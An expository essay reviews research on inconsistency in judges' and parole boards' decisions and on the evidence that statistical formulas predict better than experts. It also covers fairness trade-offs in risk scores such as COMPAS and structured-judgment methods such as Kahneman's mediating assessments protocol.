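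The best-known example is asylum, where a US immigration judge decides whether an applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution at home. Each court assigns applications to its judges largely at random. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed almost 80,000 cases from 2000 to 2004. In Los Angeles, 23 judges had each heard at least 50 Chinese applicants, and their grant rates ranged from 9% to 81%. For Colombian applicants in Miami, the rates ranged from 5% to 88%. If the Miami judges with the lowest and highest rates had comparable applicants, they would have disagreed in at least 83% of cases. Even without the highest and lowest rates in each city, the range is 71 percentage points in Miami and 50 in Los Angeles. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found grant rates between 22.9% and 83.3% among New York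 judges for 2007 to 2014.

Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, think researchers have read too much into these numbers. Even when a court assigns cases at random, two of its judges may not be comparable. They may have served in different years, when different people were applying, or one may get more cases involving children. Some people also decide whether to apply only after they learn who their judge is. Auerbach and Sobel therefore keep only people who applied before a court assigned them a judge, and compare each judge with others who were sitting on the same day. That leaves 92,218 applications in 16 courts.

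They also object that grant rates alone do not show how often judges agree, as in Fischman's example of two judges who each find for the plaintiff half the time. They ask instead how often the judge assigned to a case and a randomly chosen colleague would have reached the same result. The colleague never decides the case, so they estimate each judge's probability of granting asylum from recorded facts such as nationality, language and date of application. From those probabilities, they estimate that the two judges would agree in between 62.7% and 88.4% of cases.

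To narrow the range, Auerbach and Sobel have to assume something about the applicant's evidence, which is missing from the data. If that evidence made no difference, agreement would be 73%. But two judges who heard the same strong testimony would both become more likely to grant asylum, which would raise agreement. Auerbach and Sobel prefer to assume that the missing evidence raises agreement as much as the recorded facts do, which gives 78.2%. They conclude that the blanket condemnation of these courts is largely unsubstantiated.

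They are right that the difference between the two most extreme judges is a poor guide to the typical difference. But 78.2% agreement means that about one applicant in five would have had a different result from another judge who was in court that day. Courts that refuse almost everyone also raise the average. The West Los Angeles court granted 8.8% of applications, and two judges who each refuse 91% must agree at least 82% of the time, whatever they think of the evidence. In New York, which granted 55.8%, agreement was only about 60%, assuming the missing evidence made no difference. A New York judge's chance of granting a given application differed from a colleague's by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 in West Los Angeles.

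Auerbach and Sobel's way of counting outcomes probably raises measured agreement too. Judges granted or denied asylum in only about 40% of the cases. Applicants abandoned or withdrew many of the others, and Auerbach and Sobel count all of these as "not granted". They have a good reason, since the choice of judge may influence whether someone gives up. But many of these applications would presumably have ended the same way under any judge, so the disagreement rate among applications that a judge rules on is probably higher than one in five.

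Their preferred figure also depends on the assumption that judges interpret the missing evidence in the same direction. If a detail makes an applicant more credible to one judge, it cannot make the applicant less credible to another. This excludes some pattern noise in advance, because pattern noise includes such differences. Without the assumption, agreement could be as low as 62.7%.

### Bail in Harris County

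The Harris County study by Manchanda and colleagues compares magistrates with each other and with themselves. Under a 2019 court settlement, the county releases most people arrested for misdemeanours without a hearing. Six groups still go before a magistrate, including people accused of domestic violence, repeat drunk drivers and those arrested while on bail. The magistrate hears a prosecutor and a public defender, then either grants a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, or sets a sum the defendant must pay to be released. The magistrates granted a personal bond in 17.5% of the 22,361 cases.

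The researchers tested whether a short set of rules could reproduce each magistrate's decisions. They set aside the cases that every good decision tree for that magistrate got wrong, then fitted a single tree, at most five questions deep, to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, this tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

That figure overstates how closely the magistrates follow rules. For one magistrate, Judge 4, the final tree was right 92% of the time, compared with 66% for the best tree before the removal. Some of the improvement comes from allowing the final trees to be more detailed, and the rest comes from taking the failures out of the test.

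The magistrates also seem to follow different rules. Age was important in predicting the decisions of all 21, and the number of previous warrants was important for 19. Whether the defendant was African American was among the fifteen most important facts for 12 of them, although that alone doesn't show that race caused any decision. Trees fitted to one magistrate's decisions often predicted another's poorly. The trees for Judge 16 were wrong about 6% of the time on that magistrate's own cases and far more often on those of Judges 1 and 8. In one group of 493 family assault cases, the trees for Judges 1 and 17 predicted opposite decisions in 420. These are disagreements between two models, however, and neither model predicts its magistrate's decisions perfectly.

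Manchanda and colleagues therefore also compared actual decisions in similar cases. They took a case from one magistrate and looked for cases with nearly the same recorded facts, giving extra weight to the offence, the defendant's age and the county's own bail criteria. They then picked one such case from the same magistrate and one from a colleague, and checked whether each had the same outcome as the original. They repeated this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates. Similar cases had the same outcome about 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, and about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. The researchers call the 55% figure close to random guessing.

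The 76% measures a magistrate's consistency only indirectly, because the two cases are similar but not identical. Some mismatches are occasion noise, and others reflect real differences between the defendants. The figure may also be a little high, since the detailed results put most magistrates between 60% and 80%, with many below 70%. Comparing the two percentages is more useful. If the cases are matched equally well in both, the 21-point difference is the effect of changing the magistrate.

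But the matches may not be equally good. The magistrates had somewhat different caseloads. A model given only the facts of a case could identify the magistrate 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance, so a magistrate's own cases may resemble each other in ways that the matching missed. The researchers had also removed the decisions that didn't fit each magistrate's usual pattern, which makes every magistrate look more self-consistent and probably widens the gap.

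The comparison with random guessing is also doubtful, because it assumes that two unrelated cases would have the same outcome half the time. Since 82.5% of defendants were refused a personal bond, two cases drawn at random from the whole set would match about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²), and similar cases should match at least that often. The 55% match rate would make sense if the researchers sampled equal numbers of both outcomes, which they do not say they did, or if magistrates with few cases and unusually high grant rates had a large influence on the average. Until that is clear, the figures are decent evidence that the magistrate affects the outcome, but a poor measure of the size of that effect.

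The researchers removed about 18% of all decisions. They checked 100 of these by hand, and data errors or unrecorded facts explained every one. On one form, somebody had ticked more than one type of bond, so the database recorded a release even though the magistrate had written reasons against it. Another defendant had missed a court date, but he told the magistrate that he had been in custody elsewhere at the time. In two family assault cases that looked alike in the data, the magistrate released one man and not the other because the second assault was much worse.

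The same kinds of facts must also be missing from many of the cases that stayed in the study, so some of the differing decisions in similar cases are probably reasonable too. It is hard to say how many, because magistrates have to give reasons when they require payment, and a reader who looks for a reason will usually find one. Reading the forms for a sample of well-predicted cases would help show whether unrecorded details are just as common there.

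### Meal breaks and the order of cases

There is less evidence on occasion noise, because measuring it requires comparing the same judge's decisions on different occasions. The most famous study, *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), examined 1,112 rulings over 50 days of hearings by eight judges who headed parole boards in Israel. The judges took two food breaks a day, a late-morning snack and lunch. They ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners at the start of each session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who are tired from making repeated decisions choose the easier option of refusing.

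This interpretation depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their strength. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, found that the two were related. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and within each prison's group, those without lawyers usually went last. Prisoners without lawyers succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation.

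Simulations in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) show that sensible planning by judges could produce a good part of the decline in favourable rulings without any judge being tired or hungry. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes, compared with five for refusals. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will fill the last slots with short ones, which are mostly refusals.

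The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in 2017 that if hunger affected people this strongly, everyone would have noticed long ago. A fall from 65% to almost nothing would mean that the merits of a prisoner's case hardly counted by the end of a session. Hunger or fatigue may still have some effect, but these data can't show how large it is, because the prisoners' places in the queue weren't assigned at random.

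*Decision Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) has a better design. It looks at US asylum judges, who receive cases in an order that has little to do with the cases' merits. A judge who had just granted asylum was up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant the next application. The researchers think that judges, like gamblers who expect tails after a run of heads, don't expect several good cases in a row. They estimate that the order of cases changed about 2% of decisions.

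The effect of case order is small compared with the difference between judges. In New York, swapping one asylum judge for another changed an applicant's chances by about six times as much on average. But case order is only one source of occasion noise. None of the large studies described here gave judges the same case twice, so none measured total occasion noise.

### Parole board members

Few studies have directly measured how much parole board members differ from one another. The Israeli study examined the timing of a board's decisions rather than differences among its members. These differences are also hard to observe because members decide in panels. Where a release requires a unanimous vote, as it now does in Louisiana, each release shows only that no member objected, and a refusal may reflect the view of a single member. To measure the differences, a researcher would need the individual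 votes and some assurance that the board had not assigned certain members to certain kinds of prisoner.

Claims about noise in parole therefore rest mainly on studies of judges. The comparison is reasonable, since judges and parole board members both weigh a person's record and guess at future conduct, often from a file. But board members come from a wider range of occupations than judges, and they may differ more. Clancy and colleagues cite research in which parole officials relied on about five facts or sets of facts, but this doesn't show how much the officials differ, because two of them could each rely on a different five.

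## Why formulas often predict better than experts

Noise limits how accurate judges can be as a group, whereas a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. A consistent formula can still be inaccurate, but in well over a hundred studies since the first half of the twentieth century, experts have rarely predicted better than formulas.

### From Meehl to the meta-analysis of 2000

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison between experts and formulas famous with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed studies in which experts and a formula predicted outcomes, such as how professors would rate new PhDs, from facts such as test scores and grades. The experts combined the facts in their heads, while the formula combined them by a fixed rule. According to Dawes's 1979 article *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, about ten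 years after the book Meehl could point to only one study in which the experts had done better, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg disputed even that one.

In 1996, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Formulas predicted better than experts in 64 studies, experts predicted better in 8, and the two tied in 64. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the results statistically in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%.

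Nearly half the comparisons between formulas and experts were ties, which summaries of this research often leave out. A tie still favours the formula if it costs less than the expert's time. Most of the studies dealt with health and behaviour rather than courts, although parole violation was one of the outcomes.

In the comparisons, experts and formulas usually had the same information, and Dawes limits his claim to that situation. In practice, experts may know things that the formula leaves out, and Meehl accepted that a rare, decisive fact such as a newly broken leg can justify ignoring a formula. The research is therefore good evidence that people are worse than formulas at combining facts, but weaker evidence about the value of information that only the judges have.

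### Goldberg's model of the judge

Statisticians normally build a formula from past outcomes. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked what could be done without outcome data. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely callers are to kill themselves and only occasionally learns what happened to them.

Goldberg's answer was to model the expert. The expert first judges a set of cases, each described by the same few numbers. A regression then finds the weights on those numbers that best reproduce the expert's judgments, and the weighted sum replaces the expert in new cases. The regression uses no outcome data, so its weights reflect only how the expert usually responds to the numbers.

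To test this, Goldberg needed a task with known answers. He used data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. They had seen 861 psychiatric patients' scores on a personality test and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Each patient had eleven scores, and the psychologists believed that these interacted in ways a simple weighted sum would miss.

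Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation between the ratings and the patients' actual diagnoses (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. This is a small gain, but 25 of the 29 models scored higher than the psychologist they were based on, and the other four scored at most 0.01 lower. When Goldberg built the models from a seventh of the cases and tested them on the remaining patients, they still scored higher 79% of the time.

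A formula based on actual diagnoses did much better than the models. It added three of the eleven scores and subtracted two others. It achieved 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 29 psychologists.

### Why consistency helps: the lens model

It may seem odd that a copy can beat the original. Goldberg's explanation is that boredom, fatigue and distraction make experts judge identical cases differently on different days. This is occasion noise, and a regression over many cases largely averages it out. The lens model, which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleagues developed, shows how much the noise costs. In its simple form:

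accuracy ≈ *G* × *Re* × *Rs*

- *G* is how well the expert's weights match the right ones (more exactly, the correlation between the predictions of the expert's model and those of the best weighted sum).
- *Re* is how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcome.
- *Rs* is how well a weighted sum reproduces the expert's own judgments, and so roughly how consistent the expert is.

Suppose *G* is 0.9, *Re* is 0.7 and *Rs* is 0.6. The expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.38. The model of the expert uses the same information and the same weights but is perfectly consistent, so *Rs* becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.63.

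The simple form leaves out any skill that a weighted sum can't capture. The full equation is:

accuracy = *G* × *Re* × *Rs* + *C* × √(1 − *Re*²) × √(1 − *Rs*²)

Sometimes an expert rates a case higher than their usual weights imply. *C* measures whether the outcome in such cases also tends to be higher than the best weighted sum implies. *C* will be positive if the expert has noticed a real interaction between the facts or has useful private information. In the example, the product of the two square roots is 0.71 × 0.80 = 0.57. The expert has to make up a gap of 0.25, so *C* would have to be above 0.25 / 0.57 = 0.44 for the expert to beat the model.

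The psychologists in Goldberg's study had an average *C* of 0.08. They noticed something that their models didn't capture, which raised their accuracy by about 0.05, but their inconsistency lowered it by about 0.07.

An expert can have a low *Rs* because their judgments are inconsistent or because they consistently follow a rule too complicated for a weighted sum to reproduce. Goldberg cites a decade of research in which simple weighted sums predicted experts' judgments about as well as the experts' reliability allowed, which suggests that most of the shortfall from a perfect *Rs* in tasks like his came from inconsistency.

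Modelling one expert removes only that expert's occasion noise. Any fixed mistake, including a prejudice, stays in the model's weights. Averaging several people's judgments can also remove some of the differences between them. Goldberg's average of the ratings from all 29 psychologists scored 0.35, which beat the typical model of a single psychologist. A model of this average did slightly worse (0.33), presumably because there was little noise left to remove. But averaging requires all 29 people to judge every case, and few courts could afford anything like that.

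### Dawes and equal weights

Goldberg's explanation suggests that the experts' weights contain knowledge worth keeping. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this by comparing the experts' models with formulas whose weights were random, except that each fact had to count in the right direction. Better grades, for instance, always raised a student's predicted success. They made 10,000 such formulas for each of five prediction tasks, and also tried giving every fact the same weight. The table, from Dawes, gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the true values. The last column is for a regression fitted to actual outcomes and tested on new cases.

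| Task | Experts or other judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
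| Value of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well overall as the models of the judges, and equal weights beat the models in every task. So the judges' weights seem to have contained little useful knowledge beyond the direction in which each fact counts.

Equal weights work because moderate changes to the weights have little effect on the ranking. If two facts, *X* and *Y*, are uncorrelated and measured on the same scale, the correlation between *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* is 0.80, even though each sum doubles the weight of a different fact. The correlation between *X* + *Y* and *X* + 2*Y* is 0.95. In three of the four tasks with a regression result, equal weights beat the regression, whose weights partly reflect accidents in a small sample. Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact before trusting regression weights over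 equal ones.

An expert still has to choose which facts go into the formula, even if the formula combines them better. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did.

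Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%. Goldberg then rescaled some very unevenly distributed financial ratios and found that 72% of the models beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time, more often than either the officers or their models.

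Given these results, the simplicity of risk tools is less of a weakness than it seems. If only the rough size of each weight matters, Kentucky's points table and the PSA's rounded weights lose little accuracy. *Psychological AI* describes a method for predicting missed court dates that uses machine learning to choose the facts, runs a regression and then deliberately rounds the weights.

However, most of the correlations in the table are low. A university dean complained to Dawes that the admissions formula correlated only 0.4 with later ratings of students and the committee's ratings only 0.2, and that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that the formula explained 16% of the variance and the committee 4%, and asked why anyone thought the remaining 84% was predictable. Much of the variation in who commits crimes may also be unpredictable. Pretrial tools make many mistakes, but a judge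 does not necessarily have a better option.

### Bail judges in New York City

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared New York City bail judges with an algorithm and had to deal with both private information and selective labels. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that judges there decide on release by predicting whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore trained the algorithm mainly on missed court dates, and "crime" in their headline results means a missed court date. They used gradient boosted trees, which build many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

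Courts assign cases to these judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the people whom lenient judges had released, because their later conduct is known. The algorithm then chose which of them to detain, riskiest first, until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. The people it left free came back to court at a higher rate than those the stricter judges had released. This comparison uses only observed conduct, so it largely avoids the problem of selective labels.

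A broader simulation re-ranked all defendants by predicted risk. It produced up to 24.7% less crime with the same number of people in jail, or up to 41.9% fewer people in jail with no more crime. These figures are less certain because they depend on an assumption about how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities. The judges may have cared about violence or racial inequality as well as missed court dates, but if they were pursuing those goals, they should have done better on them than the algorithm did. The results don't cover everything a judge might reasonably consider, such as whether a defendant would lose his job if jailed.

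Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated Goldberg's experiment on a much larger scale. They trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' conduct, and it too outperformed the judges. The judges' departures from their usual pattern presumably reflected both private information and noise. On average these departures made their decisions worse, so the noise seems to have outweighed the private information. But some of the gain may have come from averaging across many judges, which removed differences between them as well as each judge's inconsistency from day to day.

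In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a test that gives judges more benefit of the doubt. It checks whether a judge's decisions could be explained by some fixed view of how bad each kind of error is, along with some private information. Suppose the people a judge releases from one group often miss court, while the people the judge detains from another group could not have been as risky under any plausible assumption. No such view would explain both choices, so the judge must be misjudging the risk. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the New York City judges he studied make systematic mistakes of this kind. The other judges may be making mistakes that the test can't detect.

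### The New York parole board

Laqueur and Copus studied the New York State Parole Board in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (2022). Using data on prisoners whom the board released between 2012 and 2015, they combined several machine-learning models to predict arrests, and arrests for violent felonies, within three years. They then estimated the risk of the prisoners whom the board had not released. By what they call a conservative estimate, the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising either arrest rate, while also eliminating racial disparities in release rates.

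If twice as many people leave prison and the arrest rate stays the same, the number of arrests still rises, at least in the short run. A policymaker would have to weigh those arrests against the extra years people would otherwise spend in prison. Predictions may also be less certain for people the board refused than for detained bail defendants. For example, a prisoner's attitude at the hearing may have influenced the board without appearing in the data.

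The board did not necessarily misjudge these prisoners' risk either, since parole boards consider more than risk. Laqueur and Copus say they aim to measure what is lost when decisions are not based on risk. Their result suggests that the loss is large, but someone who thinks a low-risk prisoner should sometimes stay in prison for other reasons could accept the estimate and still support the board.

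### Lay people against COMPAS

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published a study that seemed to contradict the older research. They recruited 400 people online, most with little or no experience of criminal justice, and gave each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants from a public set of COMPAS data. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

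In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people in the three other datasets they tried. One reason for the original result was that Dressel and Farid told participants after each answer whether it was correct. Judges rarely get such feedback, and algorithms had an especially large lead when Lin and colleagues withheld it. Algorithms also did better when the descriptions contained more facts, as real case files do.

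The first experiment therefore shows that COMPAS, a commercial product, had little advantage over untrained people given a few facts and constant feedback, not that people generally predict reoffending as well as formulas. Neither study tested judges in court with a defendant in front of them, so the New York studies are better evidence about judges, despite the assumptions they rely on.

### What the simulations take for granted

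The New York simulations assume that the formula's decision always takes effect. In practice, judges can usually reject it, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the available evidence that introducing scores has changed judges' decisions only modestly, if at all. The simulated gains are therefore best read as an upper limit on what a formula could achieve.

These comparisons also depend on the outcome the formula predicts, which in the parole study was arrest. If police are quicker to arrest members of one group, a formula will correctly predict a higher arrest rate for that group, even if its members commit no more crimes. Judges who were trying to predict crime would then look worse than they are, because the study would check their predictions against arrests.

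One remedy is to measure reoffending by convictions instead of arrests, as *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* does, so that a wrongful arrest doesn't count. But this doesn't remove the problem entirely, because people whom the police watch more closely are more likely to be caught for the crimes they do commit.

### Racial bias and the conflict between fairness measures

A biased formula affects everyone it scores, not only the defendants who come before one judge. The best-known accusation of such bias is *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not charged with a new crime over two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. COMPAS's maker, then called Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for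 both groups. Roughly 60% of the defendants rated medium or high risk in each group went on to reoffend.

Both sides were broadly right about the numbers. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that an imperfect formula can't satisfy both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *s* the share of its reoffenders whom the formula rates as high risk, and *v* the share of its high-risk people who do reoffend. In a group of *N* people, the formula correctly labels *spN* people as high risk. These are a share *v* of everyone with that label, so the number it labels wrongly is *spN*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives:

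false positive rate = *s* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If a formula catches the same share of reoffenders in two groups, and the same share of the people it labels high risk reoffend, the group with the higher reoffending rate must have a higher false positive rate. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and 500 reoffend in the first and 300 in the second. The formula catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it labels high risk reoffend. It then wrongly labels as high risk 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend in the first group (40%) and 120 of the 700 in the second (about 17%).

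| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| People wrongly labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

To equalise the false positive rates, the county would have to accept that people labelled high risk reoffend at different rates in each group, or catch a smaller share of the first group's reoffenders. The conflict disappears only if the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the formula never wrongly labels anyone high risk. Replacing COMPAS with judges' predictions would not avoid the conflict, because the proof doesn't depend on who or what assigns the label.

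So ProPublica's figures alone do not show that COMPAS treated black and white defendants of equal risk differently. But they do show that a black defendant who would not have reoffended was about twice as likely to get a label that could count against him as a white defendant who also would not have reoffended. And if the difference in recorded reoffending comes partly from policing, equal scores do not reflect equal risk as closely as the records suggest. The proof does not determine which standard should take priority, because that is a moral question.

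Leaving race out of a formula's inputs doesn't fully remove its influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white ones, so a formula that uses age also partly reflects race. Leaving out a characteristic can even create unfairness. Women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a formula that ignores gender may overstate women's risk. Developers can instead adjust the data beforehand or add a fairness constraint when they fit the formula, but they still have to choose which kind of fairness they want.

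The judges with whom formulas are compared can themselves be biased. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the nearly random assignment of New York City judges to estimate the average risk of white and black defendants, including those whom judges had detained. It attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between the two groups to the judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk. A model built in Goldberg's way to predict those decisions would probably copy much of that gap and apply it consistently. A formula fitted to outcomes would not copy the judges' decisions directly, but it could still pick up bias from the police and court records used to measure those outcomes.

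## Using a formula as an intermediate step

People often combine facts badly, and a formula can do this for them while leaving them the decision. The decision-makers first split the question into a few separate assessments. They score each one independently, on its own evidence, and a fixed rule such as an average combines the scores into one figure. Someone forms an overall judgment only after this step, and that person must consider the figure but may depart from it.

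### The Israeli army interviews

Kahneman tried this in the mid-1950s as a lieutenant in the Israeli army's psychology branch. He described it to the writer Annie Duke in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*. Army interviewers used to talk to each recruit, form an impression and give a single score, and these scores predicted later performance poorly. Kahneman, who had just read Meehl's book on experts and formulas, chose six traits, including sense of duty, sociability and what was then called "masculine pride", and wrote questions for each. The interviewers had to score one trait before moving on to the next.

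The interviewers hated having to give each recruit six separate scores, and one complained, "You are turning us into robots." Kahneman offered a compromise. Once they had finished the six scores, they could close their eyes and rate how good a soldier the recruit would be.

The army compared the ratings with the recruits' performance some months later. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old interviews had. To Kahneman's surprise, the closing judgment did just as well as the average and added information beyond the six scores. He therefore gave it the same weight as the six scores combined, according to a passage from his book quoted in *Daniel Kahneman on Conducting Better Interviews* (Batista, 2021).

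Two equally good predictors are better together than alone if they don't always agree. Suppose each has a correlation *r* with the outcome and they have a correlation *q* with each other. The correlation of their average with the outcome is then:

*r* × √(2/(1 + *q*))

If *r* is 0.30 and *q* is 0.60, the average is about 0.34. There is no gain if *q* is 1, because the closing judgment then only repeats the scores.

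The army story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It comes mostly from Kahneman's own recollections, which include no figures. He also changed several things at once (the questions, the separate scores and the timing of the overall judgment), so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

### The mediating assessments protocol

More than sixty years later, Kahneman, Sibony and the strategy scholar Dan Lovallo adapted the interview for business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019). They call the method the mediating assessments protocol, or MAP. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an extract from *Noise*, describes reducing noise as one of MAP's main purposes and recommends it to government agencies as well as companies.

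A board considering a takeover would first list a handful of topics to assess, such as expected savings and the quality of the target's managers. The team investigating each topic ends its chapter with a rating of how strongly the evidence in that chapter alone supports the deal. Board members review the ratings one at a time, first individually and then as a group, and hold back general comments until all the ratings are on display. They then discuss the deal as a whole and vote. To save time, the board considers any make-or-break topic first, and ends the discussion at once if it learns of a fact that would rule out the deal, such as accounting fraud.

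A parole board could do much the same. Its assessments might be the risk score, conduct in prison, completed programmes, and plans for work and housing. Each member would rate the last three separately before hearing colleagues' views. MAP's advice to compare each case with known earlier ones would help here. A member would say that a prisoner's release plan was better than about 70% of those the board had seen, instead of calling it "strong", a word colleagues might interpret differently.

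Unlike the army interview, MAP has no fixed rule for combining the ratings. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against explicit weights because executives reject them as mechanical and because the importance of one criterion may depend on another. This probably makes MAP easier to adopt, but it leaves people to combine the ratings, the step where formulas have the clearest advantage over human judgment.

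No controlled trial of the whole protocol seems to exist. The 2019 article describes one venture capital firm whose members thought that MAP saved time and had led to better decisions on several investments. It adds that "quantitative effects will take years to assess". The case for the method therefore rests on evidence about its parts.

### How much noise comes from combining the facts

Using a formula as an intermediate step makes most sense if much of the noise enters when people combine facts, not only when they collect them. The 1979 federal sentencing survey is evidence that it does, since every judge saw the same seven facts about each offender and the sentences still differed by years. But some of that difference was disagreement about what punishment is for, which a fixed rule removes only by building in one of the competing views.

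Studies of hiring and university admissions come closer to isolating the effect of how information is combined. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples in which experts and a formula used roughly the same information about each candidate. The table gives the average correlation between each method's predictions and what later happened.

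| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Student grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and in many cases had more information than the formula. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people collect information well but combine it less well. However, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest correction for formulas that fit their original sample too closely. These results also measure accuracy, which experts could lose through a shared mistake as well as through noise.

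The better test of noise is whether people agree more when they score the parts separately. The US National Institutes of Health had refused to adopt separate ratings for research proposals because nobody had tested them on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes ran such a test at scientific conventions and reported it in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (2006). Some participants gave each talk one overall rating, and others rated it on five criteria. Separate ratings produced more agreement in four of the six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three of those four. A second experiment, with posters, also found more agreement with separate ratings, but chance could explain the difference.

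The separate ratings also varied less in 35 of 43 sessions, but this doesn't necessarily mean the raters agreed more about which talk was best, because an average of five numbers tends to vary less than a single number.

*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) reports later experiments in which people evaluated colleges and job applicants. In the college experiments, separate ratings followed the stated facts more closely than overall ratings did. They also matched people's choices between pairs of colleges better when people judged 10 colleges, but not when they judged 60. Participants still preferred to give overall ratings. One explanation the researchers tested is that an overall rating makes it easier to let in an appealing but illegitimate reason. If so, a court would have a reason to distrust the preference.

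### What people can add to a formula

Asking people for ratings is worthwhile when they can add something to the recorded facts, and in some fields they clearly do. The pathologists in the Hodgkin's disease study recorded features that predicted survival once a formula had combined them. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, a 1990 study by Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch, looked at five business forecasting problems and found that a mix of model and manager always beat either alone. On average, the mix explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two. The managers had inside information that the models lacked, so the result may not carry over to people who have only a file.

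The evidence on parole interviews is less encouraging. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of 1,035 Pennsylvania prisoners. Officials interviewed them for parole in 1977 and 1978 and rated each prisoner's risk of future crime, among other things. The parole board followed the interviewers' recommendation in all but one of 743 final decisions. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with any measure of failure, while a formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22.

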